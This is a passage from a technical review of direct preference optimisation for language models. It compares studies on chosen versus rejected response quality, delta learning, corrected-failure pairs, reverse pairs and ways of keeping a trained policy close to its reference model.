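| Best policy with mostly bad rejected responses | 29% | 70% | 1% |

Making the rejected responses worse makes the trained policy worse here. Average responses are then seldom rejected, so their ratio of chosen to rejected appearances is almost as high as that of good responses. This may be another reason Xiao and colleagues got poor results when they rejected the lowest-scoring of many samples.

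Pan and colleagues nonetheless conclude from the formula that the chosen responses matter most, for two reasons. First, if two sets of rejected responses differ only where chosen responses are rare, the best policy is nearly the same for both. That is true, but the two sets in the table differ where chosen responses are common. Second, when β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, the best policy equals the chosen distribution, so a model should not become much better than its chosen responses.

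This second argument depends on an unusually large β. Suppose half of the reference policy's responses are good, 60% of the chosen responses are good, and the rejected ones come from the reference policy. The best policy then gives good responses 60% of the time with β = 1, but 98% of the time with β = 0.1, where the exponent is 10.

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, approach the same relationship from the other side. If the chosen responses come from the reference policy and π* is the policy we want, they find that the ideal rejected distribution is

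$$\pi_r(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}{\pi^*(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}$$

This is Pan and colleagues' formula solved for π_r. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem 20% of the time, we want to raise that to 90%, and β = 0.1. The chosen responses are then right 20% of the time, and the rejected ones need to be right about 15%. So in theory, with unlimited data and a perfectly fitted policy, a small but consistent difference between two mediocre sets of responses is enough to produce this improvement.

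Pairs from a maths verifier fit the theory less well. When both responses are ordinary samples, they are independent given the prompt. But right answers are never rejected, so the ratio is infinite for every right answer, and the formula implies only that right answers should get all the probability. PACE's corrections also break the independence assumption, because the model generates each one with a failed attempt in its context.

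### Changing one side at a time

Pan and colleagues tested their conclusion on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a Llama model that had had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. For each prompt, they gathered responses from existing datasets and other models, scored them with a reward model, and kept five, labelled from best to worst. They trained with β = 0.1 and averaged the results over three runs. The table shows the scores for 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, with the average rewards of the chosen and rejected responses in brackets. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled win rates.

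| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 12.7 | 76.8 |
| Best (−0.9) | Worst (−8.5) | 36.5 | 80.4 |
| Best (−0.9) | Low (−4.9) | 34.5 | 80.8 |
| Best (−0.9) | Medium (−4.2) | 34.2 | 80.2 |
| Best (−0.9) | High (−3.2) | 33.6 | 79.0 |
| High (−3.2) | Worst (−8.5) | 30.9 | 79.5 |
| Medium (−4.2) | Worst (−8.5) | 26.7 | 78.6 |
| Low (−4.9) | Worst (−8.5) | 25.8 | 79.3 |

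Improving the chosen response from low to best raised its average reward by 4.0 and the win rate by 10.7 points. Worsening the rejected response from high to worst lowered its reward by 5.3 and raised the win rate by only 2.9 points. Per unit of reward, changing the chosen response had about five times the effect on the win rate.

On GSM8K, however, accuracy varied by only 1.8 points when the chosen response changed, and by the same amount when the rejected one did. The evidence that the chosen response's quality matters more than the rejected one's therefore comes mainly from a chat benchmark, where a judge model compares whole answers, and it may not apply to mathematics.

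A second experiment separated the quality of the chosen response from the size of the gap. With identical chosen responses, widening the average reward gap from 1.9 to 3.5 raised the win rate from 31.6% to 33.0%. On another dataset, widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 raised the win rate from 28.4% to 29.2%. Better chosen responses with a similar gap added 7.1 to 8.7 points. (Pan and colleagues also report gains of 3.0 to 4.6 points from a wider gap at supposedly constant chosen quality, but the chosen responses in those comparisons had different average rewards.)

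Where a response comes from may also matter. Starting from pairs of best and low responses, they rebuilt 10% of the pairs to include a response from Tülu-3-8B-SFT. The win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, and GSM8K accuracy from 80.8% to 82.2%. The gain in win rate is larger than the 2.9 points they got by varying the quality of the rejected responses across its whole range, though the gain on GSM8K is not. They describe the new responses as rejected, but the procedure in their appendix makes the model's response the chosen one whenever it scores higher than the existing chosen response, so some of the gain may come from better chosen responses. With weaker chosen responses, the same change added only 1 or 2 points.

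### Weak pairs that improve a stronger model

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can learn more from the difference between two responses than from either response alone. Under their hypothesis, a pair can help even if the chosen response is no better than the model's own responses, as long as it is better than the rejected one.

Their simplest test used the number of bold section headings as a stand-in for quality, because it is easy to control. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averages 5.9 headings per answer before training.

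| Training | Headings in chosen | Headings in rejected | Headings after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |

Fine-tuning on answers with three headings moved the model towards using three. DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected answer had two trained it to add more, and it ended up turning nearly every word into a heading. The result supports the hypothesis but also shows a risk, because the pairs rewarded extra headings without setting a limit.

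With ordinary answers, the effects are smaller. Geng and colleagues removed every UltraFeedback response by a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct initially averaged 63.9 over eight benchmarks. Fine-tuning it on the remaining chosen responses lowered the average to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5. In another test, the chosen responses came from the 8B model itself and the rejected ones from a 3B model. DPO on these pairs raised the average to 64.3, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2.

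Geng and colleagues' main experiment is a cheaper version of the Tülu 3 recipe. The original collects responses from strong models to 271,000 prompts and has GPT-4o judge them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts, took every chosen response from one small model and every rejected response from a still smaller model in the same family, and used no judge. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which Pan and colleagues also used.

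| Model or training pairs | Average of 11 benchmarks | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT before training | 57.2 | 76.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 79.8 | 39.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 81.5 | 40.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 83.4 | 42.6 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 | 84.2 | 42.6 |

The best small-model pairs matched the original data. Qwen 2.5 3B is a weak teacher on average, but it scores 63.1 on MATH, twice as much as Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which makes the MATH gains less surprising. The GSM8K results are better evidence that a weaker model's answers can improve a stronger model. Qwen 2.5 1.5B scores only 66.2 on GSM8K, almost 10 points below the model being trained, yet pairs with its answers as the chosen responses raised that model's accuracy by 3.8 points.

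Geng and colleagues also tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Results improved as the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses grew, then levelled off once the gap reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale. The quality of the chosen responses mattered while the model that wrote them was weaker than the one being trained, but made little difference beyond that. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, helped only when the responses came from a stronger model.

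Two pairings, which preferred the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B or the 14B model, made Tülu-3-8B-SFT worse. Both answers in each pair were much better than anything Tülu-3-8B-SFT would write, and both became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was teaching the model to avoid good answers. This is a reason for methods that use a stronger teacher to take the rejected response from the model being trained rather than from a second strong model.

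They also explain the effect with a proof for a simple classifier. Each teacher's labels pull the model towards that teacher, including its mistakes. Training towards the more accurate teacher and away from the other moves the model along the difference between them, which points partly towards the truth however poor both teachers are. The rest of that difference comes from the teachers' mistakes, and with many input dimensions it is unlikely to line up with the student's own mistakes. For example, with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with accuracies of 70% and 60% would improve a student that is 80% accurate. The proof assumes that the teachers' errors are random apart from their accuracy, but two language models from one family may well share mistakes with each other and with the student.

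According to Lambert, the OLMo 3 and SmolLM 3 teams reasoned similarly, but they took their chosen responses from a strong model, so those recipes don't test whether weak chosen responses are enough.

### What rejecting the model's own failures adds

In another PACE ablation on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, replacing the rejected responses with what Rao and colleagues call random negatives lowered the score from 22.2 to 19.8. Supervised fine-tuning on the corrections alone lowered the model's score from its starting value of 17.9 to 11.0.

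The PACE paper doesn't define "random negatives", which makes the 2.4-point drop hard to interpret. If the rejected response was picked at random from the same two failures, it would match PACE's choice half the time, so such a large drop would be surprising. If it came from a different question, the model could tell the responses apart by topic and would learn little about its mistakes. The second reading seems more likely, since the paper contrasts random negatives with "hard, on-policy" ones. In that case, the result shows that it helps to reject a real failure on the same question, but not that it matters which failure is rejected.

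When both samples fail, PACE rejects the one with the higher probability. In *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that rejecting the least likely response often produces pairs that are trivially easy to separate, which supports PACE's rule. As written, the rule compares total log-probabilities, which are usually lower for longer texts, so it will also tend to reject the shorter failure. This could help, because Razin and colleagues found that long rejected responses are associated with likelihood displacement.

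The supervised result conflicts with another of Pan and colleagues' theorems. They consider training in which the chosen responses are fixed and the rejected ones are fresh samples from the current policy. For small β, they show that

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}\;\approx\;\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_c}\log\pi_\theta(y|x)+\frac{\beta}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)$$

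The first term in the brackets is the loss for supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. The rejected responses contribute only to the KL penalty, because a policy's probabilities always add up to one. Making a response sampled from the policy less likely makes others more likely, and over many samples these effects cancel out.

In their experiment, the two kinds of training did give similar results. With UltraFeedback data, this form of DPO had a 37.6% win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and scored 79.7% on GSM8K, compared with 35.8% and 79.5% for supervised fine-tuning. In the PACE ablations, by contrast, supervised fine-tuning scored half as high as DPO.

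One difference is that PACE rejects only wrong answers. Let p be the pass rate and g the gradient of a response's log-probability. The average of g over all the policy's samples is zero, so

$$p\;\mathbb{E}[g\,|\,\text{right}]+(1-p)\;\mathbb{E}[g\,|\,\text{wrong}]=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad-\mathbb{E}[g\,|\,\text{wrong}]=\frac{p}{1-p}\;\mathbb{E}[g\,|\,\text{right}]$$

On average, pushing down typical wrong answers thus has the same kind of effect as pushing up the model's own right answers, but its size depends on the pass rate. The two effects are equally large at a pass rate of 50%, while at 5% rejecting a wrong answer has about a twentieth of the effect of choosing a right one. On the hard questions where PACE writes corrections, the useful part of the first updates should therefore come almost entirely from the chosen response, so an unsound correction would do the most harm on those questions.

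This calculation covers the average effect at the start of a round. PACE uses one failure per question, favors likelier failures and keeps the same one for the whole round, so later updates could differ considerably.

The supervised run also trained on corrections alone, whereas full PACE includes natural pairs, which seem to make up most of its data for Llama. The gap between 11.0 and 22.2 therefore reflects both the missing contrast and the missing natural pairs. A fair test would fine-tune on the chosen responses from both kinds of pair.

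### Can these findings be reconciled?

Pan et al. and Geng et al. started from the same model and reached similar win rates on AlpacaEval 2 with very different chosen responses. Pan et al.'s best pairs gave 36.5%, and Geng et al.'s pairs, which chose Qwen 3B responses over Qwen 1.5B responses, gave 36.1%. Geng et al. had more than six times as many prompts, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that the quality of the chosen responses limits how good the trained model can be.

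Even Pan and colleagues' results show something like delta learning. Training on pairs that preferred a low-quality response to the worst one raised the win rate from 12.7% to 25.8%, an increase more than half as large as the gain from their best pairs.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from how the two groups created the gap between chosen and rejected responses. Geng and colleagues always preferred the larger of two models from one family, so the differences were similar from prompt to prompt. Pan and colleagues mixed responses from many models and ranked them separately for each prompt, so the worst response could be bad in a different way each time. Consistent differences add up over a dataset, while inconsistent ones partly cancel out. Neither group tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, a model's own failures should make good rejected responses, because a model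 tends to repeat its mistakes.

The benchmarks also differ. The quality of the chosen response had a large effect on chat win rates and a small one on GSM8K. Judges on chat benchmarks reward qualities such as detail and tone, which a model can copy from a better answer. Solving a maths problem depends more on avoiding errors, which a model can learn by comparing right and wrong solutions, even if the right one is plainly written.

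PACE's supervised result also fits the delta learning pattern. Fine-tuning on the corrections lowered the score by 6.9 points, much as fine-tuning on weak responses lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average by 7.8. The corrections are apparently poor examples to imitate, but they are still better than the failures they replace. This suggests that a corrected solution must be better than the rejected attempt in a way that applies to other problems, but doesn't have to be better than the model's typical work. A correction that reaches the right answer by invalid steps may not meet this standard, even though it passes the verifier.

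### Failures that would be right for another prompt

A model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training it against a response to one prompt can make that response less likely on others. In the pen problem, one failed attempt calculated 20 − 3 = 17, which is wrong for four pens but would be right for one. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* proposes adding a second pair for such failures, with the failed response as the chosen one.

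The method works on instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as a required keyword or an exact number of bullet points. It trains Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the teacher.

1. Qwen writes three responses to each of 2,000 prompts. Of these 6,000 responses, 3,420 satisfy some constraints but not all, and 2,428 of those satisfy at least half.
2. The teacher writes a hint that lists the broken constraints, the changes needed and the content worth keeping. Qwen rewrites its response with the hint and the failed attempt in view.
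3. If the rewrite satisfies every constraint, it becomes the chosen response and the failure the rejected one. This gives 1,443 forward pairs.
4. The teacher decides whether the failure would be a good response to a similar prompt. It excludes factual, mathematical and logical errors, as well as unsafe or incomplete responses. For the rest, it writes the prompt that the failure does satisfy, called the achieved prompt.
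5. A separate check confirms that the failure fully satisfies the achieved prompt, that the rewrite is clearly worse there, and that the prompt doesn't ask for a copy of the failure. Of 316 candidates, 282 pass and become reverse pairs.

One original prompt asks, in part, which country has the world's largest clock, and requires the answer to be in Ukrainian. Qwen instead described the world's largest country. The achieved prompt asks for the largest country, so Qwen's response is the better answer to it. Most cases are simpler, and over half involve format or structure.

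Human readers checked 200 held-out examples without knowing which response was the failure. The majority agreed with the reversed preference in 99% of cases and found 91% of the prompts natural. Only 83% of the examples met all four audit criteria, mostly because a second teacher, Kimi K2.6, produced weaker prompts.

The researchers then compared DPO training on the forward pairs alone with DPO training on both kinds of pair. For each of 146 held-out examples, they checked which response had the higher implicit reward per token.

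| Training pairs | Correct ranking, original prompt | Correct ranking, achieved prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 99.3% | 6.8% |
| Forward, with 282 duplicated | 99.3% | 6.8% |
| Forward and mechanically reversed | 95.9% | 32.9% |
| Forward and reverse | 100.0% | 62.3% |

After ordinary correction training, the model's implicit rewards almost always favoured the rewrite, even under a prompt that the failure satisfied better. The reverse pairs largely corrected this, but the average reward difference under the achieved prompts was only just above zero, and more than a third of the rankings were still wrong. The mechanically reversed pairs, which only changed the broken constraints in the original prompt, helped less, so the wording of the achieved prompt seems to matter.

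This test measures only rankings. The clearest effect on what the model writes appeared on Multi-IF, a benchmark of three-turn conversations in eight languages in which each turn adds instructions.

| Turn | Before training | Forward pairs only | Forward and reverse pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.7 | 87.2 | 87.9 |
| 2 | 78.1 | 75.8 | 79.2 |
| 3 | 69.5 | 66.1 | 70.5 |

Training on the forward pairs alone improved the model's score on the first turn but lowered it on the second and third. On the third turn, the score fell in all eight languages. The model's answers also got longer. On IFBench, another instruction-following test, their average length grew from about 1,600 tokens to 5,900 with forward pairs alone and to about 2,600 with the reverse pairs added. On a test of retail customer-service tasks, the score fell from 43.8 to 36.6 with forward pairs alone and stayed at 43.8 with both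 kinds.

The reverse pairs helped partly because their prompts matched their responses, not only because they restrained training in general. When the researchers shuffled the achieved prompts so that they no longer matched their responses, the third-turn score was 68.3, which was better than with forward pairs alone but still below the starting model. Raising the number of reverse pairs from about 20% to 30% of the number of forward pairs lowered the IFBench average from 35.5 to 32.8.

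Some of the advantage may come from how the models were compared. Both trained for 100 steps, which is about 2.2 passes over the smaller forward-only dataset and 1.9 over the combined one. The forward-only checkpoint from step 60 scored higher on IFBench than the model trained on both kinds of pair (36.2 against 35.5). But its third-turn score was only 66.7, so longer training doesn't explain the multi-turn loss. The researchers repeated the ranking test and IFEval with three random seeds, but report no repeated runs for Multi-IF. On IFEval, the advantage shrank from 2.9 points in the main run to an average of 1.0 point across the three seeds.

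The harm from ordinary correction pairs may be smaller in mathematics. The model scored 94.8 on MATH-500 before training, 94.0 after training on forward pairs and 95.0 after training on both kinds. None of the pairs contained a corrected maths error. PACE's pairs didn't damage Llama's general abilities either, though Rao and colleagues did not test long conversations.

A separate experiment on function calls is closer to the pen problem, because a call can be correct except for one argument that would suit a different request. With 342 forward pairs and 51 reverse pairs, ranking accuracy under achieved prompts rose from 75.9% to 82.4%. On tau-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the overall score was 49.7 before training, 40.0 with forward pairs and 47.9 with both kinds.

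For a maths failure such as 20 − 3 = 17, a script could change "4 pens" to "1 pen" in the question, and a verifier could confirm that the answer is now correct. The reverse pair might then not need a teacher. This would work only when the failed solution is sound for the altered question, which rules out failures with invalid steps.

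## What keeps the trained model close to its reference?

Training on corrected answers can change behaviour that the pairs don't cover, such as how a model handles the third turn of a conversation. Keeping the trained policy close to its reference reduces this risk. The β in the DPO loss, pairs that are already fairly likely under the reference, and a short training run can all help. Many iterative methods also update the reference after each round, which keeps each step small but lets the total distance from the original reference grow.

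Rao and colleagues' measurements only weakly support their claim that correcting failures keeps a model closer to its reference than searching through many samples does. PACE moved Llama about as far from the reference as plain sampling with two responses per question did. Sampling at N = 16 moved it farther, but by roughly the amount that the larger number of pairs would produce.

### Why distance matters

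A model can lose old abilities while it learns a new task, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that the KL divergence between the trained and original models, measured on the new task, predicts how much the trained model forgets. This held for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Distance also matters because preference data cover only a few of the possible responses. Kim and colleagues prove that the DPO loss leaves the policy free everywhere else. If a policy minimises the loss, it still does so after all the responses in the data lose the same share of their probability and the freed probability goes to any other text. Suppose the data for a prompt consist of one pair, and β = 0.1:

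| | Chosen | Rejected | Everything else | DPO loss | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2% | 2% | 96% | 0.693 | 0 |
| Policy A | 10% | 1% | 89%, in the old proportions | 0.585 | 0.09 nats |
| Policy B | 0.1% | 0.01% | 99.89%, all on one nonsensical response | 0.585 | 9.2 nats |

The table assumes that the reference generates the nonsensical response once in 10,000 samples. Policy B is useless, but its loss is the same as policy A's, because both make the chosen response ten times as likely as the rejected one. Ordinary training would be very unlikely to reach policy B from one pair, but the loss doesn't rule it out.

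### What β can and cannot do

In the objective from which DPO comes, β is a price on distance, and it does limit how far the best policy can be from the reference. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, give the limit as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

where Δr is the average reward gained. The reference pays no penalty, so a policy that beats it can't pay more in penalty than it gains in reward. If the pass rate rises from 20% to nearly 100% at β = 0.1, the limit is 8 nats, while the actual distance of the best policy is 1.61. Yamamoto and Kawahara conclude that stored knowledge is in danger when training goes far past the optimum, and not because of the shape of the loss.

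However, the DPO loss has no finite optimum when the same response wins every comparison. Suppose response A beats response B in 90% of comparisons. The loss is lowest when β times the gap in log-ratios equals ln 9, so the best gap is about 22 at β = 0.1 and 2.2 at β = 1. A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference. If A wins every time, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, whatever the value of β.

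Kim and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the gradient. In their idealised setting, a step makes a response more likely whenever it wins a larger share of its comparisons in the data than the model predicts. The model's prediction is always below 100%, so a response that always wins gets pushed up indefinitely. (In a real network it may lose probability instead, through likelihood displacement.)

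A verifier's labels are always one-sided. Human data have the same problem when each pair gets only one label, because a response that 73% of people would prefer then looks like a unanimous choice. In 2024, Azar and colleagues argued against using DPO on such deterministic preferences, as *SeRA* (2025), a paper on selecting preference pairs, recounts. They proposed IPO instead.

In the PACE experiments, the short training run probably did more than β to keep the model close to its reference. Rao and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, batches of 128 pairs and two passes over the data. With 6,197 pairs, this is about 97 updates per round.

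### Stronger penalties

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that a KL penalty is too weak to stop a policy from exploiting errors in the reward it has learned. They measure how well the data cover a policy with a coverage coefficient:

$$\mathcal{C}^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

The coverage coefficient grows with the probability ratio, while the KL divergence grows only with its logarithm. Suppose the reference model writes a bad response once in 10,000 samples, and an error in the learned reward scores it 1 point above every other response. At β = 0.1, the KL-penalised optimal policy writes this response 69% of the time. The policy's KL divergence from the reference is 5.7 nats, but its coverage coefficient is about 4,700, so the data contain almost no information about what this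 policy does.

χPO adds a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which depends on the square of z, the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. In the loss, it replaces each log z with z + log z. In the same example, the optimal policy under this loss produces the bad response less than 0.1% of the time.

Huang and colleagues prove that the amount of data required for χPO depends on how well the data cover the good policy one hopes to match. Existing guarantees for DPO depend instead on coverage of the worst-covered policy the model could represent. They also show that adding to DPO a supervised term on responses from the reference model doesn't give the stronger guarantee for general language models.

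This caution limits how much the model can improve on hard maths problems. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time and the verifier is right, the KL-penalised optimum at β = 0.1 solves it 99.6% of the time, while χPO's optimum solves it only about 9% of the time. A smaller β would let χPO raise the probability of correct solutions further, but it would do the same for false positives.

The guarantee also assumes that both responses come from the reference policy and that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with bounded rewards. Ordinary samples with verifier labels meet the first condition but not the second. PACE's corrections meet neither, because the model is given the answer when it writes them.

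*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) removes the assumption about where the responses come from. Its method, PEPO, splits the data into parts and trains a separate lightweight copy of the model on each. To generate an answer, it gives each response roughly the lowest probability that any copy gives it, then rescales the probabilities. A response therefore stays rare if only one copy gives it a high probability.

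Their theorem covers only a setting with finitely many prompts and responses, in which the policy is a table of probabilities. The bound grows with the square of the number of possible responses, so it says little about the amount of data a language model would need. The experiments are more informative. Barla and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and measured how often each trained model's answers beat those of the model it started from:

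| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with a supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 76.1 | 70.7 | 69.7 |
| Mistral, 7B | 87.2 | 82.8 | 72.4 |

Each figure comes from the epoch that scored best on the test itself, so all are somewhat inflated. χPO assumes that the reference model wrote the responses, but other models wrote those in UltraFeedback. Barla and colleagues say the difference narrows when the reference writes them, so χPO may be the better candidate for self-generated pairs. PEPO is also awkward in iterative training because it produces a combination of several models rather than one set of weights that could start the next round.

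### Stopping early and renewing the reference

Stopping training early is the simplest way to keep the model close to its reference, but it requires a good signal for when to stop. In Barla and colleagues' experiments, DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped a lot, for every model they tried. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was worse than the best checkpoint. This is to be expected, since policies A and B above have the same loss. Maths training has a better signal, because a verifier can score fresh answers to held-out problems at every checkpoint.

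Kim and colleagues favour renewing the reference after each round, as PACE does, together with fresh data, because training can then reach good responses that the original model and dataset hardly covered. But renewal removes the link to the original model. If every round reached the optimum for the same reward, the policy after T rounds would be

$$\pi_T(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{T\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

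which is the optimum of a single round with β/T. Four rounds at β = 0.1 would therefore allow as much movement as one round at 0.025. Suppose the model starts with a pass rate of 20%, and β = 1:

| Round | Pass rate | KL from previous round | KL from original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 65% | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 83% | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 93% | 0.04 | 1.27 |

Each of the four rounds moves the policy by at most 0.12 nats of KL divergence, and the four divergences sum to 0.36. But the final policy is 1.27 nats from the original, because the divergences between successive policies need not sum to the divergence between the first and last. Someone who checks only the distance from the current reference could miss most of the drift.

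The frequency of updates also matters, at least in self-distillation, a related method. There, a copy of the model that also sees a solution acts as the teacher, and training pulls the model towards the teacher's probabilities. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of updating this teacher during maths training. A frozen teacher gave an average score of 71.9 on five benchmarks, and replacing it with the current model every ten steps gave 72.9. Moving the teacher 5% of the way towards the current model at every step gave 65.3, while a similar total update made once every ten steps gave 71.8. These results favour occasional updates over continuous ones, though DPO's reference plays a different role from the teacher.

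### How far best-of-N sampling moves

Selecting the best of N responses changes the distribution of outputs without any training. The standard formula for the size of this change is an upper bound:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{best-of-}N}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\;\le\;\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

The bound comes from giving each response a rank u between 0 and 1 according to its reward, so that an ordinary sample is equally likely to have any rank. The best of N samples has rank u with density Nu^(N−1), and the average logarithm of that density is the right-hand side. The bound is 0.19 nats at N = 2 and 1.84 at N = 16. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) notes that earlier papers treated the formula as exact, until later proofs showed it is only an upper bound. According to *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, it is tight under some assumptions.

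A verifier gives all correct answers the same score, so the assumption that no two responses tie fails. Selection can then only filter out wrong answers. If the model solves a problem half the time, picking a correct answer from sixteen samples whenever there is one moves the distribution by only 0.69 nats, compared with 1.84 nats if there were no ties.

This bound applies to the sampler, not to a model trained on its output. DPO learns from both the chosen and the rejected responses rather than copying the distribution of the chosen ones, and how far it moves the model from the reference depends on β, the learning rate and the number of updates. The trained model can end up much closer to the reference than the sampler is, or much further away.

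### The minimum distance for a hard problem

Rao and colleagues use a different bound, which does concern the trained model. Let α be the reference's success rate on a problem and η the success rate after training. The KL divergence then splits into four parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\eta\ln\frac{\eta}{\alpha}+(1-\eta)\ln\frac{1-\eta}{1-\alpha}+\eta\,D_{\text{right}}+(1-\eta)\,D_{\text{wrong}}$$

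D_right is the KL divergence between the two policies restricted to correct responses, and D_wrong is the same for incorrect ones. Neither can be negative, so the first two terms together are a lower bound on the distance. This is a case of the data processing inequality, since reducing responses to "right" or "wrong" can't make the two distributions easier to tell apart.

For problems first solved on the Nth attempt, Rao and colleagues estimate α as 1/N. For large N, the limit becomes roughly η ln N − H(η), where H(η) = −η ln η − (1 − η) ln(1 − η). Raising the success rate to 0.9 takes at least 0.37 nats from a starting rate of 1/2, and at least 2.18 nats from 1/16. Their version that averages over the plausible values of α gives 0.51 and 1.88 nats, respectively.

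The PACE paper's lower bound on the shift from the reference model is correct, but it depends only on the success rates before and after training, so it applies to any method that achieves the improvement, including correction. If a model's success rate on a problem rises from 1/16 to 90%, the model has moved at least 2.18 nats on that problem, whether its chosen response was sampled or made by correcting a failed answer. The bound therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that heavy sampling forces large shifts and that PACE avoids them by drawing only two samples.

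PACE also isn't limited to easier problems, since it writes corrections for the problems on which both samples failed. At a pass rate of 1%, sixteen samples give a usable pair 15% of the time. PACE would give one about 35% of the time if a third of its corrections passed the checks, as the timing figures roughly suggest. The bound therefore suggests that PACE's data could require larger shifts from the reference model than data from sixteen samples.

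The bound shows that a method that teaches the model to solve hard problems reliably can't also keep it very close to the reference on those problems. The target of 0.9 is hypothetical, though, and none of the trained Llama models came near it on average, so the actual shifts could be much smaller.

### The measured distances

Rao and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the trained Llama models and the reference on MATH500 problems. The table lists this divergence, the average number of training pairs, and the accuracy on MATH500, which was 29.0% before training.

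| Method | KL divergence | Pairs | KL per 1,000 pairs | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | 0.0029 | 6,197 | 0.00047 | 36.6 |
| N = 2 | 0.0031 | 5,246 | 0.00059 | 36.5 |
| N = 4 | 0.0045 | 9,692 | 0.00046 | 36.5 |
| N = 8 | 0.0058 | 13,224 | 0.00044 | 36.1 |
| N = 16 | 0.0071 | 16,241 | 0.00044 | 33.6 |

The paper stresses that the divergence at N = 16 is more than twice PACE's. But PACE and N = 2 barely differ in divergence or accuracy, and the paper reports no spread for the divergences. So most of PACE's advantage over N = 16 comes from drawing fewer samples rather than from correcting failures.

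The number of pairs explains the trend equally well. More pairs mean more updates, about 254 per round at N = 16 compared with 82 at N = 2. A straight line through the results for N = 2 and N = 16 predicts the other two sampling results to within about 5%. Sampling sixteen answers also moved the model slightly less per pair than sampling two did. If rare successes forced unusually large shifts, we would expect it to move the model more per pair.

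PACE's divergence is about 16% below that line. The gap could be a real benefit of correction, but it is hard to tell without repeated measurements. In another experiment, Rao and colleagues trained on equal numbers of pairs but don't report the divergences.

The unit of the reported divergences is also unclear. If sampled accuracy rose from 29.0% to 36.6%, the average divergence from the original model over whole responses would have to be at least 0.013 nats, more than four times the reported 0.0029. The published accuracies come from always taking the most probable token, so they don't strictly contradict the reported divergence. More likely, the divergences are averages per token or are measured from the previous round's model. An average of 0.0029 nats per token would add up to almost 0.9 nats over a 300-token solution. Rao and colleagues state neither the unit nor which round's model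 they used as the reference, so the figures are useful for comparing the methods but not as absolute distances.

### How likely is a correction without the answer in view?

A correction is effectively off-policy if it is improbable when the prompt contains only the problem. *P²-DPO* (2026) likewise defines on-policy responses as those with non-negligible probability under the reference model. It also argues that a model can't learn responses the reference would never generate. This is too strong for language models, which give every text some probability, but learning to produce a very improbable response reliably does require a large shift from the reference.

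The formula for splitting the KL divergence gives a useful limit here. Let p be the share of the reference's samples that the verifier accepts, and compare all accepted corrections with the reference's ordinary responses. Every correction passes, so η = 1, and the distance is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{corrections}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\ln\frac{1}{p}+D_{\text{right}}\;\ge\;\ln\frac{1}{p}$$

For accepted solutions found by repeated sampling, D_right is zero, so their distance from the policy is exactly ln(1/p), or about 2.8 nats at a pass rate of 1/16. On the same problem, the distribution of corrections is therefore at least as far from the policy as the distribution of sampled successes. The two distances are equal only if seeing the answer and the failure doesn't change which kinds of correct solution the model writes.

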